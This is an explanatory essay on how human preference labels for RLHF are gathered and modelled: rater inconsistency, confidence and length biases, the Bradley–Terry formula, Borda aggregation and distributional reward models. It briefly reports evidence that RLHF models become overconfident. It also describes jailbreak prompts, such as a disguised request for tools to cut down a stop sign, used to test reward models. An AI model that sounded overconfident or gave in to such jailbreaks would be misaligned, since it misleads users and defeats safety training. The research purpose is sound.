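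The psychologist Paul Slovic studied a different problem, constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question. In experiments from 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they had rejected. Similarly, raters could pick one response as the better of two but give the other a higher score, so developers could get opposite results from the same people depending on which question they ask.

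Raters may also interpret the question differently. If a user writes that they have just failed their driving test, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will favor instructions for rebooking, while one who takes it to mean supportive will favor sympathy. Psychologists use the term measurement non-invariance for cases like this, where the same question measures different things in different people. The two raters might agree about what the user needs, but which response wins the majority vote would depend on how many raters read "helpful" each way.

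Raters can also disagree with one another even when each is consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their rating never moved by more than one point. But agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, possibly because they had different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing.

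### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort raters' answers into four types. They looked for examples in PRISM, where people scored responses in their own conversations from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

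| Type | What is behind the answer | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully |
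| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or different readings of the question | A response that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not fully formed | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

These counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also sorted the cases by their own reading of the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent scores on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and take this as support for their scheme, but one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which partly guaranteed the result. Some of the score changes may also have been reasonable, because PRISM participants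 often scored several responses side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher score next to a bad response than next to a charming one.

The proposed diagnostics all check for consistency. A developer can ask the same question later, reword it, swap the order of the responses or compare a rater's answers on related items. Ghafouri and colleagues treat answers that change over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and answers that change with wording as a sign of constructed preferences. If a rater's choice changes with the order of the responses, the rater may be putting in little effort. These checks can't detect that raters understand "helpful" differently, since each rater may apply their own reading consistently.

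Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to their own values. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

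A layperson might see sabotage in the first request and an engineering question in the second. Raters scored the first about 15 points higher on average, so adding more raters wouldn't remove the effect of the wording. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, individual scores were nearly as unstable, but the averages were only a point apart. Pooling many raters mostly cancels out individual differences like those.

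In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. Raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. Inattention could explain some of this, although everyone in the data had passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless raters would also have failed on the unambiguous items, but raters who passed those checks could still have occasionally slipped with a slider.

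### What the consistency filter removes

The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but an appendix gives a smaller number. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two add up to 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines them.

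The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so dropping the other half would raise the overall average by six or seven points. Either effect is large enough to matter to a developer deciding which requests a model should refuse.

Whether the filter improves the data depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than using repeated questions. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They took a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

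This measure can penalize careful judgment. Suppose two raters score the same five self-harm prompts and five privacy prompts, and each set ranges from innocent to alarming. The first rater gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. These ratings don't vary within a theme, so the first rater's ratio is 0. The second rater judges each prompt on its merits and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes. The second rater's ratio is slightly above 1, no better than random, even though this rater may give exactly the same scores next week.

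The problem is serious in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose prompts across the whole range of harm, with an emphasis on borderline cases. A question about which objects people commonly use for self-injury could come from a worried parent, and someone who rates it much less harmful than a request for instructions is making a sensible distinction. A filter that favors low ratios would tend to keep raters who react to the topic and drop those who react to the request. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

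The filter may also remove a legitimate opinion. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, though personal traits explained only a small part of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude an entire group. But people with higher ratios tended to give much lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter would mostly remove lenient raters, whatever their background. The researchers say that whether filtering would produce a better reward model is an open question.

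### Confident wording, length and headings

Consistent ratings can also be biased. A rater who trusts a confident tone today will probably trust it next week, so retesting may never reveal the bias.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers scored responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. The simplest explanation is that a false statement takes more work to spot than a refusal. But raters might have noticed the errors and not minded them, in which case the scores would reflect a real, if unwise, preference.

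A second experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers secretly instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than the models' ordinary ones, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Asking raters specifically about accuracy therefore doesn't solve the problem, because tone influences that judgment too.

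Raters' overall impressions of a response also affected how they judged specific errors. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also tended to find more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a response's facts false.

Across all responses, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived quality. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't establish a bias. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of perceived quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF encourages overconfidence, since the models differed in other ways too.

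Length can also sway experts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practicing lawyers to compare AI-written legal work designed to differ in quality. The lawyers chose the better version 67% of the time, but the better version was usually longer. For 300 pairs, the researchers regenerated the weaker version to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. They don't call all of this bias, because a good legal memo may need extra space to cover exceptions.

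The effect isn't always large. In the comparisons examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged only about three words longer than rejected ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such features without choosing them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks text representations into features a person can name, and found that a small number of features explained most of the predictable pattern in seven feedback datasets. An earlier version of the work gives answering in several paragraphs with headings as an example.

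Whether a feature like this distorts the data depends on why raters respond to it. If a rater favors headings because they make a response easier to read, the label reflects a real preference. But a rater who favors a confident falsehood because they believe it did not want to be misled. The two cases differ in whether the rater would change the answer after learning the relevant facts, which a developer can test by giving some raters a fact-check along with the responses.

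### When unstable labels are still useful

Many comparisons are clear enough that these problems matter little. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time. Even a perfect model would be right only half the time on random labels, so at most about 60% of the labels can have been random. The real share was presumably much lower, since no reward model is perfect.

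An inconsistent answer can also come from a weak preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68% of the time after three days. This could mean that they had a firm preference on about a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest, or that they had a favorite in every pair and chose it 80% of the time. Someone who picks the same toast in 75% of contexts has told the developer something useful, and the majority of three independent answers would match their usual choice 84% of the time.

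Pooling many people's answers helps in the same way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, split its human comparisons into random halves and found that overall preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly (reliability of about 0.97). But a shared bias toward confident or longer answers would be just as reproducible, so high reliability doesn't show that the labels measure what the developer wanted.

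A vague or missing guideline can make careful raters inconsistent too. The PRISM participant who scored the neutral answer about Kanye West both 87 and 54 may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. PRISM had no guideline on whether the assistant should take sides. If a developer adds one and the scores become consistent, its absence probably caused the inconsistency. The new scores would be guideline judgments, and the participant might still have no settled preference.

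To tell a guess from a weak preference, a developer has to repeat the same comparison several times. Over ten independent repeats, a rater who is guessing would pick each response about five times, while a rater with a 75% preference for one response would pick it about seven or eight times. Varying the wording and the order would show whether the presentation causes the minority answers. To find out whether raters read "helpful" differently, the developer would do better to interview them, or to look for items on which groups of raters disagree even though they otherwise judge alike.

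Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That minimum is too low for judging individuals. On 20 repeated pairs, about 13% of guessers would match their earlier answers at least 13 times, compared with only about half of raters who pick their preferred option in each pair 75% of the time. In Ghafouri and colleagues' costing example, five raters each repeat 100 items, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 100 repeats per rater, a developer could tell most guessers from most raters with weak preferences.

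## The Bradley–Terry model and what it assumes

Repeated comparisons can show how strongly a rater leans toward one response. A reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model to express this leaning as a difference between two scores. Engineers often describe the scores as utilities, but statisticians have also used the formula to measure things unrelated to preferences, such as the strength of chess players.

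### From labels to scores

If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the formula is:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

To fit the scores, engineers look for the ones that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. For one comparison the loss is:

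loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The push to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's equals the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.5, 0.12 and 0.88 in these three cases. Labels that the reward model predicted badly therefore change it most, whether the reward model was wrong or the rater was careless.

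Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to the scores of both toasts changes no probability or loss. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the amount added can also differ from one prompt to the next. If a toast scores 4 and an explanation of a biopsy report scores 2, the labels are therefore no evidence that the toast is the better response.

The gap between two scores depends on how consistently raters choose. The gap is about 1 if a careless team picks the better toast 73% of the time, and 2.2 if a careful team comparing the same toasts picks it 90% of the time.

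### Random utility and Luce's axiom

Economists usually derive the formula from a random utility model, in which a person picks whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. Each option's utility is a fixed score plus random noise, so A has utility r_A + e_A and B has r_B + e_B. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability that it falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The rest takes four steps:

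1. Write d for r_A − r_B. The person picks A whenever B's noise is less than A's noise plus d.
2. If A's noise happens to be x, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−(x + d))).
3. Average over all values of x, weighting each by its Gumbel density, exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)). Substituting t = exp(−x) reduces the average to the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) over t from 0 to infinity.
4. The integral equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

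The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it leads to a simple result. An older model uses the normal distribution instead. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, for example when people compare typewriter carbon papers.

The derivation shows that people who maximize a noisy utility would produce labels that fit the formula, but it doesn't show that only such people would. Ralph Bradley, one of the two statisticians the model is named after, made a similar point soon after publishing it. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) observes that noisy sensations on a hidden scale are sufficient for the formula but apparently not necessary.

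The noise can also come from differences between people. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed random utility into a practical tool, explains in Access Magazine that the probabilities in his models come from a distribution of tastes. Each person could know exactly what they want, and their choices would look random only to a researcher who doesn't know who is choosing.

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an axiom about choice probabilities. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, choosing x from {x, y, z} must be as probable as first narrowing the choice to {x, y} and then picking x from that pair. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

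Suppose raters split evenly between the retirement toast with the fax machine joke and the warm toast without jokes. The developer then adds a copy of the warm toast with one word changed. If the axiom holds, each toast should get a third of the votes. More plausibly, the half who like the joke will still choose it, and the other half will split between the two warm toasts. The odds between the joke toast and the original warm toast then go from 1:1 to 2:1, although under the axiom a third option should not affect them.

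A related problem arises when raters see only pairs. Suppose the warm toast contains a spelling mistake, and the developer adds a corrected copy. Raters choose the corrected copy over the misspelled one 99% of the time, but they still split evenly when comparing the joke toast with either warm version. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict that the corrected toast beats the joke toast 68% of the time and the misspelled one only 81% of the time. The scores depend on how reliably people choose, not on how much they care, and nearly everyone chooses the corrected copy even though few people care much about one typo.

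Statisticians can test for such failures. Bradley's method compares the formula with a model that has a separate probability for every pair, and tests whether the extra freedom improves the fit by more than chance would. The formula fitted well in a taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, and Bradley found that it usually fits well for food and consumer goods. When it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, as the joke toast does. The test needs many answers for each pair, but RLHF datasets often have only one or a few.

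### Crimes, chess games and roast pork

The method of scaling paired comparisons began with judgments of how serious crimes are, rather than with preferences. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 University of Chicago students to compare 19 crimes in all 171 possible pairs and underline the more serious one. He wanted to measure how serious people judged each crime to be, and accepted that the students might be wrong by some objective standard. The resulting scale, which used the normal distribution, implied that 83% of the students would consider seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

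The Bradley–Terry formula first appeared in a 1928 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo wanted to estimate the strength of chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924 and fixed the arbitrary scale by making the players' strengths add up to 100. The Elo ratings that chess federations later adopted rest on the same model, and Christiano and colleagues compare their reward scores to Elo ratings. In chess, the model's scores measure players' ability rather than anyone's opinion or preference, and the randomness comes from players performing better on some days than on others.

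Bradley and Milton Terry worked on food, where the same formula can measure either what people like or how well a product meets a standard. In 1953 Bradley distinguished several kinds of tasting panel. Consumer panels are large and untrained, should represent the market, and judge by preference alone. Quality control panels are small and experienced, and "do not do preference testing in any way". Official graders try to apply one scoring system consistently over many years. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters by test and gave them written criteria, so they resembled a grading panel much more than a consumer panel.

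Researchers in this field already used the word "preference" loosely. Bradley noted in 1982 that a taster's response might be a preference or a judgment about an attribute such as sweetness or whiteness, but called both "preference judgments" for convenience. Agresti (1992) introduces the model with one example of each: wine tasters say which chardonnay is preferable, and fashion designers say which fabric is softer to the touch.

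This history shows that a good fit is not evidence that the labels are preferences. It isn't evidence that they are judgments either, since many tasters were saying what they liked.

### Three explanations for a 73% majority

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between the scores is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 0.99. At least three different groups of raters could have produced it:

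- **A weak preference:** every rater slightly wants A and has a 73% chance of picking it on any given occasion.
- **A misapplied standard:** every rater accepts a guideline that favors A, but it is hard to apply, and each of them gets it wrong 27% of the time.
- **Two camps:** 73 of the raters would always choose A, and the other 27 would always choose B.

The loss for this pair depends only on how many labels went each way, so it is lowest at a gap of 0.99 in all three cases. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

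A reward model trained on these labels favors A by the same amount in all three cases, but a developer would have reason to treat them differently. If everyone has a weak preference, A is slightly better for everyone. If the raters misapplied a standard, A is the correct answer and the 27 labels for B are mistakes. If there are two camps, more than a quarter of people would be better off with B.

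Thurstone acknowledged this weakness in 1927. The theory described a single observer who makes the same comparison hundreds of times and whose answers vary a little, but the data came from 266 people who answered once each. Thurstone called the substitution "a weak point in the argument" and defended it by saying that the scale predicted the votes fairly well. But predicting a group's votes well can't show whether each member is unsure or the members disagree with one another.

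Recording who gave each answer can reveal groups of raters with different preferences. In a small test in Bradley and Terry's original paper, two judges compared pork from hogs on three different diets. One judge chose the first diet in only 1 of 10 comparisons, while the other chose it in 7 of 10. The diets didn't differ significantly when the judges' answers were pooled, but analyzing the answers separately showed that the judges disagreed about which diet was best. When every pair of items is compared equally often, scores fitted to pooled answers rank the items by total wins, which for votes is the Borda count.

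Asking each rater the same question again would also identify the camps, because their members would always give the same answer. Raters who have a weak preference or misapply a standard would repeat their answer only 61% of the time, if their two answers were independent. Asking again can't distinguish weak preferences from misapplied standards, but changing the guideline might.

Assumptions about mistakes also affect the scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. With this assumption, the 73% majority gives a gap of 1.13 instead of 0.99. The difference is much greater when raters almost all agree. A 95% majority gives a gap of 2.9 under the plain formula, but the best-fitting gap is infinite under the adjusted one, because random answers alone would account for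 the whole minority.

### Is the formula preferentist?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment, which understands human values, rational choice and the goal of alignment in terms of preferences. They count RLHF as an example because it represents preferences with a reward function and optimizes that function. If they are right, a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model has taken a philosophical position, perhaps without realizing it.

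Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that giving each response a single score implies that people can always weigh their values against each other. They give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they would risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. That person may find neither option better and still not consider them equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, which means the person's preferences are incomplete.

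The formula can't represent such a gap. A 50% split means equal scores, so any clear improvement to one option should move the split above 50% in its favor. The toast with the typo shows what a gap might look like in the data. Correcting the spelling improved the warm toast but didn't settle whether warmth is better than humor.

Data collection can also remove the evidence of a gap. In the 2017 experiments on robots and games, Christiano and colleagues counted half a vote for each clip when a contractor judged two clips equally good. But they left the comparison out of the data when the contractor couldn't compare the clips, so that response had no effect on the scores.

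Developers also maximize the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that treating reward as something to optimize means accepting expected utility theory as the standard for how an AI should decide. Under this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

A defender of the model can reply that the mathematics is neutral and people add the interpretation afterward. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward function as a predictor of preferences only "if we view" it as a hidden factor that explains the person's judgments. Liu and colleagues say the hidden score measures a response's quality and, in the next sentence, call it a utility, and the equations work equally well under either description.

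This reply is right about preferences, but the assumption of a single scale remains. Thurstone also placed every crime on one scale of seriousness, and he had students underline one crime in each pair even if they had to guess. Completeness and a single scale are assumptions about whatever the scores measure, and a written standard can violate them as easily as a person's preferences can.

The rules for InstructGPT's final evaluations can produce circular preferences because they let a much more helpful response beat a slightly more truthful one. Suppose response C is entirely truthful but barely useful. Response B is slightly less truthful than C and much more helpful, so B beats C. Response A is slightly less truthful than B and much more helpful, so A beats B. But the gap in truthfulness between A and C is no longer slight, so C beats A. No three scores can reproduce these verdicts, even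 though the rater followed the rules perfectly. Developers who collect separate scores for helpfulness and truthfulness and fit them by regression still have to combine the scores at some point.

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require anyone to maximize the scores. A developer could use them only to pick out doubtful responses for a person to check. Training a model to score as highly as possible assumes that a higher score is better. The typo example is a reason to doubt this, because a small improvement that everyone notices can earn a large score. But the goal doesn't have to be a preference, since someone can train a model to write summaries that score highly as summaries without claiming that users want them.

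Fitting a Bradley–Terry model assumes that one scale can rank all the responses to a prompt, and optimizing the score turns that scale into a goal. A developer can do both without being a preferentist. The preferentist step is to describe the goal as what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score in fairly narrow settings, such as buying groceries or solving math homework, where people usually know how to weigh one consideration against another. Their objection has more force for a general assistant, which may be asked about emigration as well as groceries.

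### Models that change what the score means

Some researchers keep the formula and replace the quantity inside it. In the 2017 experiments, a video clip's score was the sum of its rewards at each moment, so a clip scored higher if more good things happened in it. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed a regret-based model, which compares each action with the best one available at the time. The best action scores zero, and anything worse scores below zero.

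Suppose one clip shows a delivery van that starts next to its destination, takes a pointless detour and arrives. Another shows a van that starts across town and makes every turn correctly, but the clip ends before it arrives. If arriving earns a large reward, the first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but the second has lower regret. The regret-based model therefore favors the second clip, because it treats the label as a judgment of how well the van drove rather than of the outcome.

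This makes no difference for a single chatbot reply. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the best possible response's score is the same for both and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The two models can differ when raters compare pieces of different conversations, or when a reply affects what happens later.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, question another part of the regret-based model, its assumption that the system will act perfectly after the action being judged. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff, which is better for a perfect driver, or a longer road inland, which is better for a clumsy one. In their belief-based model, the rater judges each action by how well they think the system would act afterwards.

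To test whether such beliefs matter, they showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the traffic rules, and others a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had watched the crash favored caution more than those who had watched good driving (p = 0.015).

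The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis excluded 113 of the 259 participants for failing quality checks, and used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The crash may also have made people think more about safety without changing what they thought the car could do, although they rated its skills lower in their written comments. The result is suggestive, but not strong evidence for the belief-based model in particular.

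If the belief-based model is right, a label partly reflects what the rater thinks a particular system should attempt. A rater might prefer a response that sends the user to a pharmacist over one that gives the correct dose, because they doubt that the chatbot would get the next dose right. The score would then depend on the rater's opinion of the chatbot and would be out of date once a better version was released.

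In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, agents moving on a grid with cliffs sometimes did better when the labels accounted for their weaknesses. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.4 points with these labels and −8.5 with labels based on perfect control. But for an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time, labels based on perfect control worked best.

Other models do not score individual responses. Bradley's test used one that gives every pair its own probability. Such a model can represent the typo example exactly, as well as the circle in InstructGPT's rules, but it needs many more parameters. For 100 responses to a prompt, it needs 4,950 separate probabilities, while Bradley–Terry needs 99 score differences. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by training a neural network that reads both responses together and predicts which one a rater would choose.

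Without scores there is nothing to maximize, so training needs a different goal. One option is a way of responding that no alternative beats more than half the time. In InstructGPT's circle, that means giving A, B and C a third of the time each. A user would then get the entirely truthful response only one time in three, which the guideline author probably did not intend.

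## Disagreement between raters and what a single score does with it

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the responses as input, but not who compared the responses or how those people understood the question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes differences between raters and between the questions they answered. Because the reward model has to give each response one score, fitting it resolves these differences somehow, even if the developer never chose a rule for that.

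### The voting rule behind the score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a single score fitted to the choices of raters who disagree ranks responses by Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against all the others. The best-fitting scores make each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so a higher-scoring response also has more actual wins.

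The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Suppose raters compare three retirement toasts. A has a joke about a fax machine, B is warm, and C is B with a spelling mistake. Fifty-one percent of the raters like the joke and rank the toasts A, B, C from best to worst. The other 49% rank them B, C, A.

| Toast | Share of votes against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
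|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (joke) | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| B (warm) | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| C (warm, misspelled) | 0.49 | 0 | – | 0.49 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest total, so the fitted score ranks B first. The best-fitting scores put B 0.71 above A, and A 0.80 above C. They predict that B will beat A 67% of the time, but B narrowly loses to A.

B leads only because C is included. Without C, A would win by 51 to 49. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) weights each opponent in the Borda count by how often it appears in comparisons. If the developer draws the two toasts in each pair independently, B comes first as soon as C makes up more than 2% of the draws. Raters who understood this could change the result by misreporting their preferences. If everyone who likes the joke claimed to prefer C, the misspelled toast, to B, the corrected one, A would come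 first with 1.02, ahead of C with 1.00 and B with 0.98.

B is still a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last and 49% of raters rank A last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls a similar result counterintuitive. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. All five rank red first or second, so red is a sensible compromise. The rule itself is harder to defend, because including a toast with a typo, which nobody would choose, determines which of the other two wins.

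Training then magnifies a small lead. As the developer weakens the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting version, the model moves toward giving only the Borda winner.

Real datasets don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Many have only one label per pair, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF then follows the majority on each pair. But with one label, the majority is a single rater's answer, so it depends on which rater was asked. If a different random rater labels each of the three pairs of toasts, the labels put B first 49% of the time, put A first 26% of the time, and form a circle the rest of the time. A reward model also generalizes between similar prompts, which pools the raters' labels again.

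Most reward models can't give every response an arbitrary score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that can only score a response by a weighted sum of its fixed features. They proved that such a model can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. Developers normally retrain the whole network, which makes the model much more flexible, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice.

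The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10 points. The average user gains 1.2 points, but answers that mention the grants lose 80% of comparisons.

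Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They don't think a developer should always favor whoever feels most strongly, since that could be dangerous. Noise in people's choices helps a little, because someone who barely cares will sometimes pick the option they like less. For raters who choose this way, *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves a limit on how far the Borda winner's average benefit can fall below the best option's.

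### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect hidden context. Like an ordinary reward model, a DPL model takes a prompt and a response as input and learns from anonymous comparisons, but it outputs a probability distribution over scores rather than a single score. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another outputs the probability of each of several fixed scores. Training raises the probability that a score drawn at random from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected response's.

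High variance in a response's ratings indicates that how good people find the response depends heavily on something outside the text. It doesn't mean that the developer has too little data, and collecting more won't necessarily reduce the variance.

DPL was tested on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels show which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The test measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses and not from hidden context. For the bell-curve version of DPL, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels. It fell to 0.53 on the combined data, even though nothing in the training data indicated that raters had answered two different questions.

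They also collected responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and paired each harmful response with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs. The rate was 4% for a model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

One of these prompts asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. DPL gave the harmful article a higher mean score than the refusal, but also a higher variance. Ranking responses by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each distribution penalizes that variance. With this ranking and the fixed-score version of DPL, the harmful response ranked higher in 13% of pairs, down from 32%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, slightly below the ordinary reward model's 68%.

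This was a favorable test because helpfulness and harmlessness directly conflict on harmful requests. Raters who answer the same question usually disagree in subtler ways.

### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes labels that Nvidia had filtered out. The researchers read samples from both datasets and sorted the disagreements by cause. The table shows the main causes, and one pair can have several.

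| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A 356-word or a 53-word answer on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
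| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong answer to a math question | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error. That is surely right about the recipes, but the categories mostly describe how the responses differ, which doesn't always explain why a rater chose one. Someone may pick the 53-word answer because they like brevity or because they are in a hurry. When a request is unclear, raters may want the same thing from a chatbot and disagree only about what the user meant. The researchers themselves agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

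They also tested whether reward models can predict which pairs of responses raters will disagree on. A model that can should give the two responses in such a pair closer scores than the two responses in a pair raters agree on. When one pair of each kind was picked at random, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels did this 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. Training on every rater's label instead gave 44% and 49%.

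Keeping all the labels should help in theory, because an even split calls for equal scores. But the developer needs scores for new responses, so the reward model has to predict from their text alone whether people would disagree, which these models evidently hadn't learned to do.

DPL's bell-curve version did only slightly better in the same test, at 55% and 57%. It also predicted poorly which response raters preferred, with 53% accuracy on MultiPref compared with 66% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers improved it by also using ties and the difference between "slightly" and "significantly" better. Their version recognized divisive pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as well as the ordinary models did.

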